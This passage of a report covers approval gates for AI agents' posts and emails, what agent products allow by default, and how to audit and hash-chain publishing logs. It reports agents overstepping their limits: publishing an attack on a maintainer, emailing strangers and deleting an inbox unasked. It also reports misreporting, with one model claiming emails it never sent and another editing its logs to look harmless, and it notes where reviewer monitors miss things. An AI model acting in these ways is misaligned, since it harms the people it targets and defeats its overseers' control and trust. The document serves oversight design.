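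Practitioners' own accounts fit these results. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people seldom fully notice their own habits. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

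Existing designs make it hard to use that attention well. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal basis, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. None had all three. Most of the commercial agents either asked the user for permission often or relied on review by a model that the user could barely see or adjust. Most did let users change their permissions later, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed. Without this ability, an operator couldn't withdraw a standing permission to blog when it turns out badly.

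### Which posts to hold

An operator can reduce the number of requests by holding only some posts. The table compares five ways to choose them.

| What the gate holds | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every post | Anything the reviewer recognises as harmful | Plausible falsehoods, and more errors as the reviewer tires | Time to read every draft, and delays |
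| First contact with a person | Unsolicited emails | Blog posts and later emails to the same person | One review for each new recipient |
| Posts that name a person | Most personal attacks | People identified only by a link, and false claims about organisations | Many reviews of harmless mentions |
| Anything outside an approved template | Insults, speculation and other free text | Wrong details in the blanks, and too many copies | Work to write the templates, and much less freedom for the agent |
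| Posts that a second model flags | Many obvious dangers, at any hour | Facts the model can't check, and permissions it misreads | Some computing, and some wrong refusals |

**A first-contact rule** would have held the Christmas emails but not the café agent's "EMERGENCY" messages to its suppliers. Existing email software can enforce much of this rule. Nylas (2026), an email service for developers, lets operators write rules that distinguish new messages from replies and that match any recipient, including hidden ones. It treats a message as a reply if the request to send it refers to an earlier message, so a rule that held only new messages would let an agent add a stranger to a reply. The operator should check every address against a list of people who have written to the agent or whom a reviewer has approved.

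A rule that holds any post naming a person would have held MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh, but it would also hold every post that thanks someone for a bug report. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) tested a rule-based gate for an office assistant, which wrongly stopped or held 7 of 205 safe operations (3.4%). For example, it treated a request to discard drafts as risky because it matched the noun but not the verb. Even at that rate, needless requests teach people to approve without reading. Also holding posts that link to discussions in which someone has refused the agent's work would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms.

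A reviewer might approve a template once, such as "Version [number] fixes the bug you reported", and let the agent reuse it. The harness can take the number from the project's records, so the agent never writes free text. The agent could still send the notice to a thousand people who reported nothing, so this gate also needs a list of recipients and a daily limit. Templates suit routine notices, but few people would want to read a blog written with them.

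Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an approval gate in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Fixed rules first let through actions that are plainly safe. For the rest, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach the reviewer directly. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one re-examines them. If an action is refused, the agent can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks a person, or stops the agent if nobody is available.

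In Anthropic's tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. An instruction such as "blog frequently" can lead to this mistake because it doesn't specify whether the agent may attack a maintainer.

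Clearer permissions should make approval gates more reliable. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) measures the share of out-of-scope actions that a reviewer model approves (the miss rate) and the share of authorised actions that it blocks (the false-block rate). As the title states, reviewer models do better when the agent's permissions are explicit. A reviewer model can check a post against "Write about your own code and name nobody" much more easily than against "blog frequently".

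In the experiment with 1,053 testers, a later version of Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved, and it was not subject to fatigue. The reviewer has also stopped a leak inside Anthropic, when an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

These figures are for commands, and posts are probably harder to judge. A command to delete a database looks dangerous, but the false claim that Heifer International had endorsed a tool looked just like a true one. A reviewer model could have caught it only by reading Heifer's reply, and Anthropic's design keeps that kind of outside text from the reviewer. An operator can let a separate fact-checking model read such sources, but must then protect that model from planted instructions.

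### An illustration with 200 drafts

A reviewer may stop more bad posts by reading only some drafts than by reading all of them. Suppose a group of agents writes 200 drafts a day, and 2% of them, or four, are bad. A reviewer who reads all 200 and catches 70% of the bad ones stops an average of 2.8 bad posts a day and misses 1.2.

Now suppose that software ranks the drafts by risk, and the same reviewer reads only the top 30. The harness publishes the other 170 unread. The number of bad posts stopped is now:

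4 × share of bad drafts that reach the top 30 × share of those that the reviewer catches

Reviewing just the top 30 drafts beats reading them all only if the share of bad drafts that the ranking puts in the top 30, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches, exceeds 0.7. If the reviewer still catches 70%, the two methods tie at best, and that requires all four bad drafts to reach the top 30. The reviewer must therefore catch a larger share when there is less to read, and the ranking must find most of the bad drafts. If both shares are 90%, the reviewer stops 3.24 bad posts a day and 0.76 get through. If the ranking finds only 75% and the reviewer still catches 90% of those, the reviewer stops 2.7, slightly fewer than the 2.8 stopped by reading everything. A random selection of 30 drafts would contain, on average, only 15% of the bad ones.

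But it is generous to assume that someone can read 200 drafts and still catch 70%. At three minutes each, that takes ten hours. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 decisions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions when the gate sent every test action for review, and 42% got through when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

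A reviewer who tired at that rate would catch about 38% of the bad drafts when reading 200 drafts but 99% when reading 30. Reading only 30 would then be better as long as the ranking placed at least 39% of the bad drafts in that 30. Turan did not measure real people's fatigue, and no real reviewer is perfect even when fresh, so these numbers only show how much the answer depends on fatigue.

An attacker can also exploit it. In the same simulation, Turan hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. A cautious gate that passed 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time, while a more selective gate stopped it every time. With several hundred harmless actions, both gates failed most of the time.

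Operators can measure both shares. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known bad items to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Adding these items before the ranking also shows how many reach the reviewer, though the harness must never publish a test item. The same framework recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the operator should slow the process, pause less important agents or find more reviewers.

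The formula counts all bad posts equally. A ranking that misses a few clumsy progress notes but catches every accusation may be worth using even if it lets slightly more bad posts through in total.

### Does a gate defeat the purpose of an agent?

People use agents to save themselves work, but approval gates leave them with some of it. One practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues that an agent saves no time if its user has to click on something every few seconds.

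This is a good objection to a gate on every action, but publishing is usually a small part of an agent's work. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents build and run scientific computations on shared computers. By default, an agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It always needs the user's approval to submit a computation, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands. Under these rules, an agent working on images of the black hole M87 went from two failed runs to a complete one in less than an hour. An agent that repairs software could find the bug, write the fix and draft the post on its own, then wait for approval only to publish.

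While a draft waits for approval, the harness can keep it in a queue and let the agent start its next task.

The operator can also relax the gate as they learn what the agent does well. Yan suggests that after the operator approves several messages to the same recipient, the system could offer to send later messages to that person without review, while still holding messages to anyone new. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. The system should therefore ask the operator to confirm the new rule and count only approvals of drafts the operator opened.

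Requiring approval for every post makes some uses less attractive. An agent can't hold a lively public conversation if each reply waits hours for approval, and an operator who wants 200 original posts a day can't read them all. Exempting replies solves most of the conversation problem. Exempting the 200 posts is harder to defend, because the first people to check them would be the strangers who see them.

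## What current agent products allow by default

Few people who install an agent will write rules for when it needs their approval. They connect an email account or a blog and leave the default settings, so the product's makers decide whether the agent stops before it posts. Some makers put the approval rule in the model's instructions, which the model can misread or forget. Others build it into the harness, which then pauses the action whatever the model decides.

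### OpenClaw's instruction file

Several of the agents in earlier cases, including MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an installation includes dozens of skills, from sending email to controlling the lights at home. OpenClaw also supplies a template for AGENTS.md, the part of the instruction file that contains the agent's operating rules. The template includes a rule on when to ask, which stays in place unless the operator changes it.

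OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, as it stood on 7 July 2026, let the agent freely read files, search the web, check calendars and work in its own folder. The agent had to ask before "sending emails, tweets, public posts", doing anything else that left the machine, or doing anything it was uncertain about.

By 12 October the project had replaced this rule. That day's copy of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent freely do "anything the user asked for", such as sending emails and posts on the user's behalf. The agent has to ask only about "public or outbound actions the user did not request". The latest copy, from 25 November, has the same rule.

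Other rules also became looser. In July the agent needed permission for any destructive command, but now it has to confirm only destructive or irreversible actions that the user didn't ask for. The ban on leaking private data, which had no exceptions, now covers only leaks to people and services the user didn't ask for. The rules no longer include "When in doubt, ask."

The new text suits ordinary requests better. Someone who tells an agent to email a colleague about a late train has already decided to send the email, but an agent following the old rule literally would have asked again. However, the old rule also made uncertainty a reason to ask. Now an agent that isn't sure whether its user wants a post has to decide for itself whether the user requested it.

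In July, the template described a user's agent in a group chat as a participant, "not their voice or their proxy". The agent now takes part as itself by default and speaks for the user when asked, so in group chats, at least, an OpenClaw agent uses its own name unless someone tells it otherwise.

### When the rule changed

OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2025) template started out much shorter, at under a kilobyte in December 2025, when the project was called Clawdis. Its safety defaults included rules against leaking secrets and running destructive commands unasked.

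The rule about posts most likely changed with a release in August 2026. Version 2026.7.1 came out on 13 July (OpenClaw, 2026). The change list in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* includes an edit to "soften group-chat guidance" and one that moved notes on tools into AGENTS.md. Both edits appear in the October template but not the July one. No entry mentions the rule on asking first, so the August date is an inference.

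Few operators would have noticed the change, because OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release covered 17,675 code changes and proposals by the project's own count. An operator who relied on the old rule would have had to compare the two templates to find out that it had been removed.

A second documentation site run by the project had the same older wording in its copy of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* on 8 July. Each agent works from the copy in its own folder, which the operator and the agent can both edit. An agent set up in June may therefore still have the old rule, while one set up in November will have the new one, even if both run the same version of the software.

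### "Blog frequently" under each version

Suppose an operator keeps the template and adds the instruction that MJ Rathbun had, to "blog frequently" about its work.

The July text lists public posts among the things an agent should ask about, which conflicts with the operator's instruction to publish often. A cautious model would ask about each post, while a bolder one would treat the operator's instruction as permission. Asking would have given MJ Rathbun's operator a chance to see the attack on Scott Shambaugh before it was published, though this operator usually told the agent not to ask.

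Under the newer text there is no conflict, because the user asked for blog posts and the agent can publish them without asking for approval. It only has to judge what the request covers. The request clearly covers a post about a repaired bug, but not an email to Shambaugh's employer. A post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice is harder to judge, because it is a blog post about the agent's work but hardly what most operators have in mind.

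The rule is harder to apply when the user sets a goal and leaves the means open. The AI Village's agents had to perform acts of kindness, and nobody told them to email strangers. An agent could reason that the user's request covered the emails, or that it should ask first because the user had never mentioned email. The July rule would have settled this by requiring permission for any email.

Both versions also let the agent "commit and push your own changes" without asking. Pushing uploads the changes to a shared server such as GitHub. If the project's files are public, anyone can read the upload, and if they contain the agent's website, the push publishes a new page. MJ Rathbun put its blog online through GitHub, so even under the July text it could have found conflicting instructions about whether it needed permission.

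### What OpenClaw's software enforces

The template only guides the model. Willison also covers the case of the safety researcher whose OpenClaw agent deleted her email without waiting for approval. Her inbox was so large that the harness had to shorten the conversation, and the shortened version left out her instruction to wait. A rule in AGENTS.md is somewhat safer than one typed into a chat because the harness can reload the file at the start of each session, but the model can still ignore the rule.

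OpenClaw can require a user's approval for an agent's tool calls, but someone has to add that check. OpenClaw's *Plugin permission requests* explains how a plugin, an optional software add-on, can hold a tool call until the user allows or denies it. If nobody answers in time, or if the harness has no way to reach anyone, OpenClaw blocks the call. The plugin's author can choose to let the call through when nobody answers in time, but blocking is the right default for an agent that works at night, because an operator who is asleep hasn't approved the call.

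This gate was not designed for essays. An approval request can have a title of up to 80 characters and a description of up to 256, which is a sentence or two. The post about Shambaugh had about 1,100 words, so the request could easily have omitted its accusations. A plugin for blog posts would have to show the full draft somewhere else. A plugin can also have the harness change a tool call's details after the user approves it, so a careful plugin author would make those changes before asking for approval and show the user the result.

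Command-line programs have their own approval settings, separate from those for the email tool. If an operator requires approval for email but lets the agent run any command, the agent can still publish through the command line, as MJ Rathbun did.

OpenClaw's bundled Policy plugin compares an installation's settings with written requirements and reports any differences. It could warn a company that someone has loosened a setting, but OpenClaw's *Policy* states that it "does not enforce tool calls", so it wouldn't stop an agent from posting.

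OpenClaw has introduced permission settings for each session for unattended runs. Scheduled and delegated work keeps the policy of the session it came from, so an agent shouldn't be able to avoid a strict session's limits by scheduling a job for later. But existing sessions keep the previous general setting, so an update alone doesn't make an old agent stricter. If another machine returns an unclear result, the software reports it as unknown and doesn't try again. The same rule makes sense for email, because retrying might send a message twice.

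Nvidia's NemoClaw package adds limits from outside the agent. According to Nvidia, it intercepts connections to any site that isn't on a list and shows them to the operator. The default list includes GitHub, which programming agents need, but not Slack, Discord or Outlook, which come with the "Open" setting. The default list would therefore hold an email sent through Outlook but allow MJ Rathbun's blog, which was published through GitHub.

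### Programming agents

OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on a sandbox that restricts the agent's commands. According to slides for a UT Austin course, the agent in a fresh installation can write files in its working folder, has no network access, and must ask permission to go beyond these limits. A command that tries to upload a blog post therefore fails or leads to a request for permission.

The user can change each part of this. One setting controls what the agent can reach, and another controls when it must ask, which can be set to "never". In an unattended run, "never" is safe as long as the network stays off, because the agent can't post from the command line. The course's sample file turns the network on, with a comment that installing software fails without it. People who do this to install a package also let the agent publish, probably without thinking about it. The agent may also be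 able to publish through tools the user has added, since the barrier doesn't cover them.

Anthropic's Claude Code leaves most decisions to a second model that reviews the agent's actions. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent found branches on the shared server and tried to delete them, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The reviewer is supposed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. A standing permission to blog is just as vague, and a similar reviewer could hold the post about Shambaugh while letting through one about a bug fix. OpenClaw's template requires much the same judgement but leaves it to the agent that would publish the post.

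Since August 2026, Claude Code sessions that change code in the background save and upload their work by default before they finish, and open a draft pull request only when the task calls for one, according to Anthropic. A pull request is a request for a project's maintainers to accept a change, and the draft label means it isn't ready for review. A draft therefore demands less of the maintainers, though on a public project anyone can still read what the agent wrote.

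GitHub has gone further in its system for running agents automatically, where often nobody is present to approve their actions. The agent describes a comment or pull request, and a separate program creates it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* cites the security risks of giving an AI direct write access, beginning with prompt injection. Whoever sets up the workflow also decides whether its pull requests start as drafts. The agent cannot override this setting, which GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* calls "a configuration policy, not a default". If pull requests start as drafts, an agent following a planted instruction could still propose a bad change, but it could not mark the pull request as finished.

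The same program can add text that isn't in the agent's draft. If an issue triggered the workflow, the program adds a line to the proposal that makes GitHub close the issue once a maintainer accepts the change.

### Assistants with access to mail

Mistral, a French AI company, has one of the strictest defaults. According to its *Safety and approvals*, Mistral's agent Work asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, such as when it sends an email through Gmail or Outlook. The rule is easy to understand because it depends on the type of action, so the agent doesn't have to judge what the user meant. It also requires the same approval for a calendar entry as for a public accusation.

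Agents from the large American companies mostly ask the user before taking consequential actions. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025, it said it had trained the model to do this, and that the user had to watch while it did tasks such as sending email. Anthropic's browser extension for Claude, first tested in August 2025, asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Google announced in January 2026 that its agent in Chrome would pause before purchases and social media posts. In late 2025, Microsoft kept its experimental agent features in Windows 11 switched off until an administrator enabled them.

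A launch announcement is weak evidence of what a product does months later. In Michael and Roesner's tests in mid-2026, ChatGPT's agent mode could open Gmail without approval, and Claude sometimes approved its own actions. In September, Meta's agent Muse sent a buyer to its user's home without his knowledge. Users are safest assuming that an assistant connected to their mailbox can send email from it, until a test with a harmless message shows otherwise.

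### Frameworks for building agents

Small companies and hobbyists build many agents from ready-made parts. If a developer forgets to consider whether an agent needs approval before publishing, every user gets the default setting from those parts.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves it to each application to provide a way to do so. Since March 2025, a tool's author has also been able to add labels stating whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, and whether it interacts with the outside world. If the author leaves out a label, the application should assume the riskier answer.

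MCP's tool labels fit publishing badly. A change counts as destructive if it removes or overwrites something, and an email only adds a message, so the developer of an email tool could honestly label it non-destructive. An application that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would then send the email at once, although nobody can take it back. To catch posts, an application has to look for tools that both change something and reach the outside world. Even then, the labels are only the developer's claims, and under the specification applications should not trust them unless they come from a trusted source.

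Two popular programming kits make approval optional. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, and the run then pauses until someone decides. Since version 1.0, released in October 2025, LangChain has let developers list tools that must wait for a reviewer, who can approve, edit or reject each call. In both kits, a posting tool runs without approval unless the developer has required it. That default is reasonable for kits that are also used to build calculators and search tools, but it means a quickly built agent will probably publish without approval.

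In Docker's agent software, a developer can write a rule that the agent must ask before using a tool, but the user can override it by choosing a general mode such as "autonomous". If the user sets such a rule during a session, the agent always asks. This gives the user the final say, but a developer who worries about agents emailing strangers can't guarantee that anyone will be asked first.

The table summarises these defaults. "Text" means the rule is an instruction the model has to follow, and "software" means the program around the model applies the rule.

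| Product and date | Default for a post or email | Text or software | Can be disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw template, July 2026 | Ask every time | Text | Yes, by editing the file |
| OpenClaw template, October and November 2026 | Send what the user asked for, ask about the rest | Text | Yes, by editing the file |
| OpenClaw with an approval plugin, 2026 | Wait for approval, block if nobody answers | Software | Yes, by removing the plugin |
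| Nvidia's NemoClaw, 2026 | Hold connections to unlisted sites, allow GitHub | Software | Yes, by approving sites or changing the list |
| OpenAI Codex, fresh installation | No network access for commands | Software | Yes, in the settings |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | A second model reviews risky actions | Software that relies on a model | Yes, by changing mode |
| GitHub's automated agents, 2026 | Draft status fixed in advance | Software | By whoever sets up the workflow, but not by the agent |
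| Mistral Work, 2026 | Ask before anything that sends or posts | Software | Mistral presents it as applying to every such action |
| ChatGPT agent mode, mid-2026 | No setting for individual actions | The model's training | No setting to change |
| OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain, since 2025 | Run the tool unless the developer marked it | Software, once marked | By the developer |
| Docker's agent software, 2026 | Follow the developer's "ask" rules until the user picks a mode | Software | Yes, by choosing a mode |

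### Rules written for visiting agents

These defaults all concern what the agent's user wants. The people who receive the posts have also begun to write rules, some of them written directly to the agent.

The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of free software projects, has drafted text that projects can copy into an AGENTS.md file. Programming agents read this file when they work on the project, whoever operates them. The text appears in *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*, which is under review and not yet official guidance. Its first rule is "Do not publish." The agent may write to a branch or a drafts folder. If the task requires sending something, the agent should write the text and tell its user that a person has to send it. The rule covers code, release notes, security warnings, web pages and mailing list replies, but not changing a label on an issue.

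The rules also require a named person to merge or post the agent's work, even if the agent has permission to do so. The agent must not sign as the contributor or claim that its work is original, because it can't check that. It should record its part in each change with a label showing whether a person or the agent decided the substance. If it can't follow a rule, it should stop and say which one.

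The foundation's main reason is legal. The draft presents the ban and the named approver as a way to qualify for the EU AI Act's labelling exemption, which depends on human review and editorial responsibility. The draft deliberately goes further than the law by banning all publishing by agents, so the project doesn't have to argue about which posts inform the public.

The draft is too confident when it argues that telling people to review doesn't stop an agent from posting, and "Telling the agent not to post does." An instruction makes a post less likely, but the deleted inbox shows that a model can lose an instruction. The foundation is more careful about human review. It warns that a project that merges an agent's work unread "has the wording but not the substance", and it advises projects to delete any rule they won't enforce.

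Google Benchmark, a tool for measuring how fast code runs, prohibits fully autonomous contributions by bots unless its maintainers approve the bot in advance. Its policy *AI usage*, dated June 2026, defines a contribution as "any externally-observable interaction with a project", which includes comments as well as code. The owner of an approved bot counts as the contributor. The policy's example is Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the other software a project depends on. People may use AI if they disclose it every time, understand the result and can defend it.

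The policy opens with a list of things AI is not, including conscious, sentient and intelligent, but the ban can be justified without these claims. A conscious agent could also flood a project with comments, and Dependabot is allowed even though it isn't conscious. Maintainers know what Dependabot does and whom to contact about it, which is a much better reason for the exception.

Scientific Python, a community of projects for research software, says in its rules for AI contributions that maintainers "should never have to argue with a bot" and that people should disclose when an AI is answering for them. It also rules out using AI on a "good first issue", the kind of beginner's task that MJ Rathbun took.

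Some projects are becoming stricter, but OpenClaw dropped its requirement to disclose AI help in pull requests. The same release probably changed its template. Where nearly every contributor uses AI, reviewers may learn little from such a disclosure.

### When the two sets of rules meet

Suppose a user tells an OpenClaw agent to repair a bug in an Apache project and submit the fix. Under the October template, the agent can submit it freely because the user asked. But if the project has adopted Apache's text, the agent should prepare the fix and let the user submit it. Neither file specifies which rule takes precedence. A well-designed agent would follow the stricter one, because doing so takes the user only a minute and gives the maintainers the review they wanted.

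A software project can't add an approval step to the software that runs someone else's agent. It can limit who merges code, which stops an agent from approving its own work in that project. But an agent with an ordinary account can usually comment, and the project can only respond afterwards by asking it to stop or blocking it.

One plugin lets OpenClaw agents post on Discourse forums. Its author announced it on the forum run by Discourse, the company that makes the software. *Plugin OpenClaw per l'integrazione di Discourse*, the Italian version of the thread, includes a post quoting that forum's rule that AI systems must never open accounts or post there. The author then released a new version, described in *OpenClaw plugin for Discourse integration*, which by default signs posts with "This content was written by AI." It can also fetch a site's rules for the model to read, and the description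 of every posting tool now includes an instruction to read them first.

This was a quick and considerate response, and new users get a label by default. But the plugin still relies on the model to read and obey the rules. It could have blocked posting until the agent had fetched the rules, which is easy to check in software. The signature also doesn't identify the operator, so a forum moderator with a complaint learns only that a machine wrote the post.

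### Why makers choose permissive or strict defaults

The best argument for a permissive default is that the user already decided on the action when they asked for it. A person who asks for an email and then has to approve it twice learns to click without reading. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this, as people approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. An agent working overnight also stops if it has to wait for an answer, and a user who finds it stuck each morning may turn off every check.

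One argument for a strict default is that the people who receive an agent's messages have no access to its settings. Users who never open the settings are also unlikely to read what the agent posts, so a permissive default mostly affects posts that nobody checks. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0004*, a set of principles for agents that help open-source maintainers, says that a tool that sends mail on a maintainer's behalf without anyone reading it "has borrowed an identity it does not own". An agent that signs with its own name avoids this objection, but it still sends messages that nobody has read. Apache Magpie also complains that some tools can silently upload to a project's main branch, and that maintainers have to find this out for themselves.

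An approval default can be so strict that many users turn it off. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people install an agent. If it sends every message without asking and 100 users turn approval on, 900 agents can write to strangers without the user's approval. If it asks about every message and 600 users get annoyed and turn approval off, 600 agents can. If it asks only before writing to someone new and 200 users turn that off, 200 agents can. Asking only about new recipients protects strangers best in this example because most users leave it on.

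OpenClaw's new rule is also narrower than its old one, and it is probably an improvement for direct requests such as an email to a colleague. Its weakness is that it depends on what the user asked for and not on who will receive the message. Under Google Benchmark's exception for bots, the recipients approve the bot before it arrives. A product can't ask every recipient in advance, but it can treat a specific request differently from a standing permission. A maker could let the agent act at once on "Email Anna that I'll be late," which specifies the recipient and the content. Since "Blog frequently" specifies neither, the product could save those posts as private drafts until the operator has chosen what the agent may publish.

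## How to audit what an agent has published

An audit examines what an agent has already published, so unlike approval gates and default settings, it can't prevent the first bad post. But it can reveal that a gate lets too much through, and it can show someone the agent has accused how the accusation came about. Auditors have to establish what the agent published and where, which agent and model wrote it, whose instruction prompted it, what the agent had read beforehand, who approved it, and what the operator did if it went wrong.

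### The publishing log

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log as any record that comes from using an AI system, including prompts, replies, tool calls and error codes. A busy agent produces far more of these records than anyone will read. A publishing log is much shorter, because it has one entry for each message that leaves the operator's computer.

Existing records tend to cover only part of what an auditor needs. A May 2026 proposal to the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, argues that an audit of an agent has to connect what the user wanted, who delegated the task, who authorised it and what the agent did. An email account's Sent folder, for example, records only what the agent did.

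The table lists the fields of a publishing log, with an invented entry for an agent that maintains a tide-table program.

| Field | What the harness records | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Position in the log, and the time in UTC | 412, 14 October 2026, 09:12 |
| Text | The exact words, with copies of attachments and linked pages | "Tidebook 2.4 no longer shows high tide in Lisbon an hour late." |
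| Destination | The page or channel, and every recipient | Tidebook's project blog |
| Account | The account, and the signature readers see | "Tidebook agent, run by Ana Reis" |
| Agent and model | Exact versions of the agent, model and harness | Tidebook agent, model 5.1, harness 2.8 |
| Cause | The timer or message that started the work, with the sender's account ID | Weekly timer, set by Ana Reis on 1 September |
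| Instructions | The version of the instruction file in use | Version 17 |
| Reading | Pages, messages and notes the agent opened before writing | Bug report 88 (from an outsider), list of changes in 2.4 |
| Approval | Who or what allowed the post, and when, or "none" | Ana Reis, 09:10, text unchanged since |
| Result | The address of the new page, or an error | Published at the address on file |
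| Follow-up | Complaints, corrections and removals, as later entries | Entry 415: a reader found the same error for Porto, and Ana Reis corrected the post |

Operators are most likely to leave out the cause and reading fields, which would have explained several of the failures in earlier cases. When the agent Ash spread an accusation for a researcher posing as its owner, the cause field would have contained an account ID that wasn't the owner's. In the AI Village, the reading field would have shown Heifer International's refusal alongside the first email that claimed the charity's endorsement.

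*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends including the exact model version in every incident report, so that investigators can group failures of the same system and try to reproduce them. It also says developers should keep a list of changes for each new version, in case a recent update caused the problem.

The table has no field for the agent's reasons. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the harness can save it, but Ezell and colleagues warn that this text doesn't always match the process that produced the action. An auditor can use the text to decide where to look, but the cause field should contain only events, such as a message or a timer.

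Most of this is easy to collect because the harness already handles the text, the account and the tool calls. A common format would make it easier still for operators. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one for all kinds of agent actions, with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. The proposal is a draft that expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

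### Protecting the log from changes

The harness should write the log, because agents' accounts of their own work are unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported emails it had never sent, and in a British government test Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The log should also be kept on a machine or account the agent has no password for. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the agent can delete the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the American standards agency, has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

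The operator could still change the log, but a hash makes changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, but changing even a comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches a given code. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64-character codes.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a log that uses SHA-256 to link each entry to the one before:

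hash of entry 412 = SHA-256(hash of entry 411, the number 412, contents of entry 412)

Suppose Ana Reis never approved the post about Lisbon, so the approval field in entry 412 of the log says "none". After a complaint, she changes it to her own name. The hash of entry 412 no longer matches the one stored in entry 413, and a program that recalculates every hash will report the mismatch.

She could hide the change by recalculating the hashes of entry 412 and every entry after it, which takes a computer less than a second. To prevent this, the harness can send the latest hash to someone else, such as a colleague, every evening. If she rewrites the log a week later, its hashes will no longer match the ones in the colleague's inbox. Kodathala suggests storage that doesn't allow overwriting, or a public register made for this purpose. Outsiders receive only hashes, so they learn nothing about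 the posts.

This precaution is not standard. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), the popular tools for recording agents' actions are made for debugging and assume that the operator is cooperative. The EU AI Act requires automatic records for high-risk systems but doesn't require those records to be protected in this way.

A chain of hashes proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the last hash was shared. The entries may have been false or incomplete from the start. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) treats showing that a record matches what an agent did as a separate problem.

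The operator also needs every version of the instruction file, with a record of when each change was made and whether a person or the agent made it. The version-control software that programmers use for code can keep this history. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the history, even if it may edit the file. MJ Rathbun's file included an instruction to tell the user about any changes, but nothing enforced it, and the operator later couldn't say when two of the most combative lines had appeared.

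### Two reconstructions

Outsiders investigated both MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh and the AI Village's email to Rob Pike. Simon Willison had a nearly complete account of the email the next day, but Shambaugh could only estimate the odds of different explanations for the attack, even after Rathbun's operator came forward.

Willison couldn't easily find the email in the Village's replay viewer, but he noticed that the page loaded what looked like full transcripts of the day. He downloaded them and had Claude Code extract everything about Pike. The timeline starts at 18:37 UTC, when the agent reported that it had found Pike's address. It had typed the subject by 18:39 and the text by 18:42, and at 18:43 it reported that it had sent the email.

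Pike's own copy supports the timeline. The agent's mailbox gave the time as 10:43 AM, and the screenshot Pike posted gives 5:43 AM. All three agree to the minute if the mailbox was set eight hours behind UTC and Pike's eleven hours ahead. (This is also a good reason to keep a log in UTC.)

The transcripts also make it fairly clear that the agent chose Pike. The timeline Willison published contains no message from a person suggesting a recipient. After the email was sent, the agent listed Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson as candidates for the next one.

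Shambaugh had to work from GitHub's public record of MJ Rathbun's comments, code and uploads, and the timestamps revealed the 59-hour stretch of activity. He also tried to learn from the agent's busiest hours, but much of its activity responded to other people, so the pattern seemed to reflect when Americans were awake. GitHub also doesn't show whether the agent decided on an upload or the operator ordered it.

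The instruction file didn't settle the matter either. Shambaugh compared the operator's copy with OpenClaw's default text, which showed what had changed but not who had changed it. The agent had published its own copy in a farewell post, and The Shamblog reports that this matched the operator's copy except that the last several lines were missing.

Shambaugh most needed the operator's messages to the agent from the eight hours before the attack. If they contained an order to attack him, the scenario he had given a 20% chance was right. If they contained only "you respond, dont ask me", the agent had most likely acted alone. A history of the instruction file would also have shown whether the operator or the agent had made the agent's character so combative. Willison knew from the start which organisation to ask, and one of the Village's creators replied to him.

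The companies whose models MJ Rathbun used may have had some of the records an investigator would need. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. But the operator had spread the work over several companies, so an investigator would have had to identify all of them and get their cooperation before the records expired.

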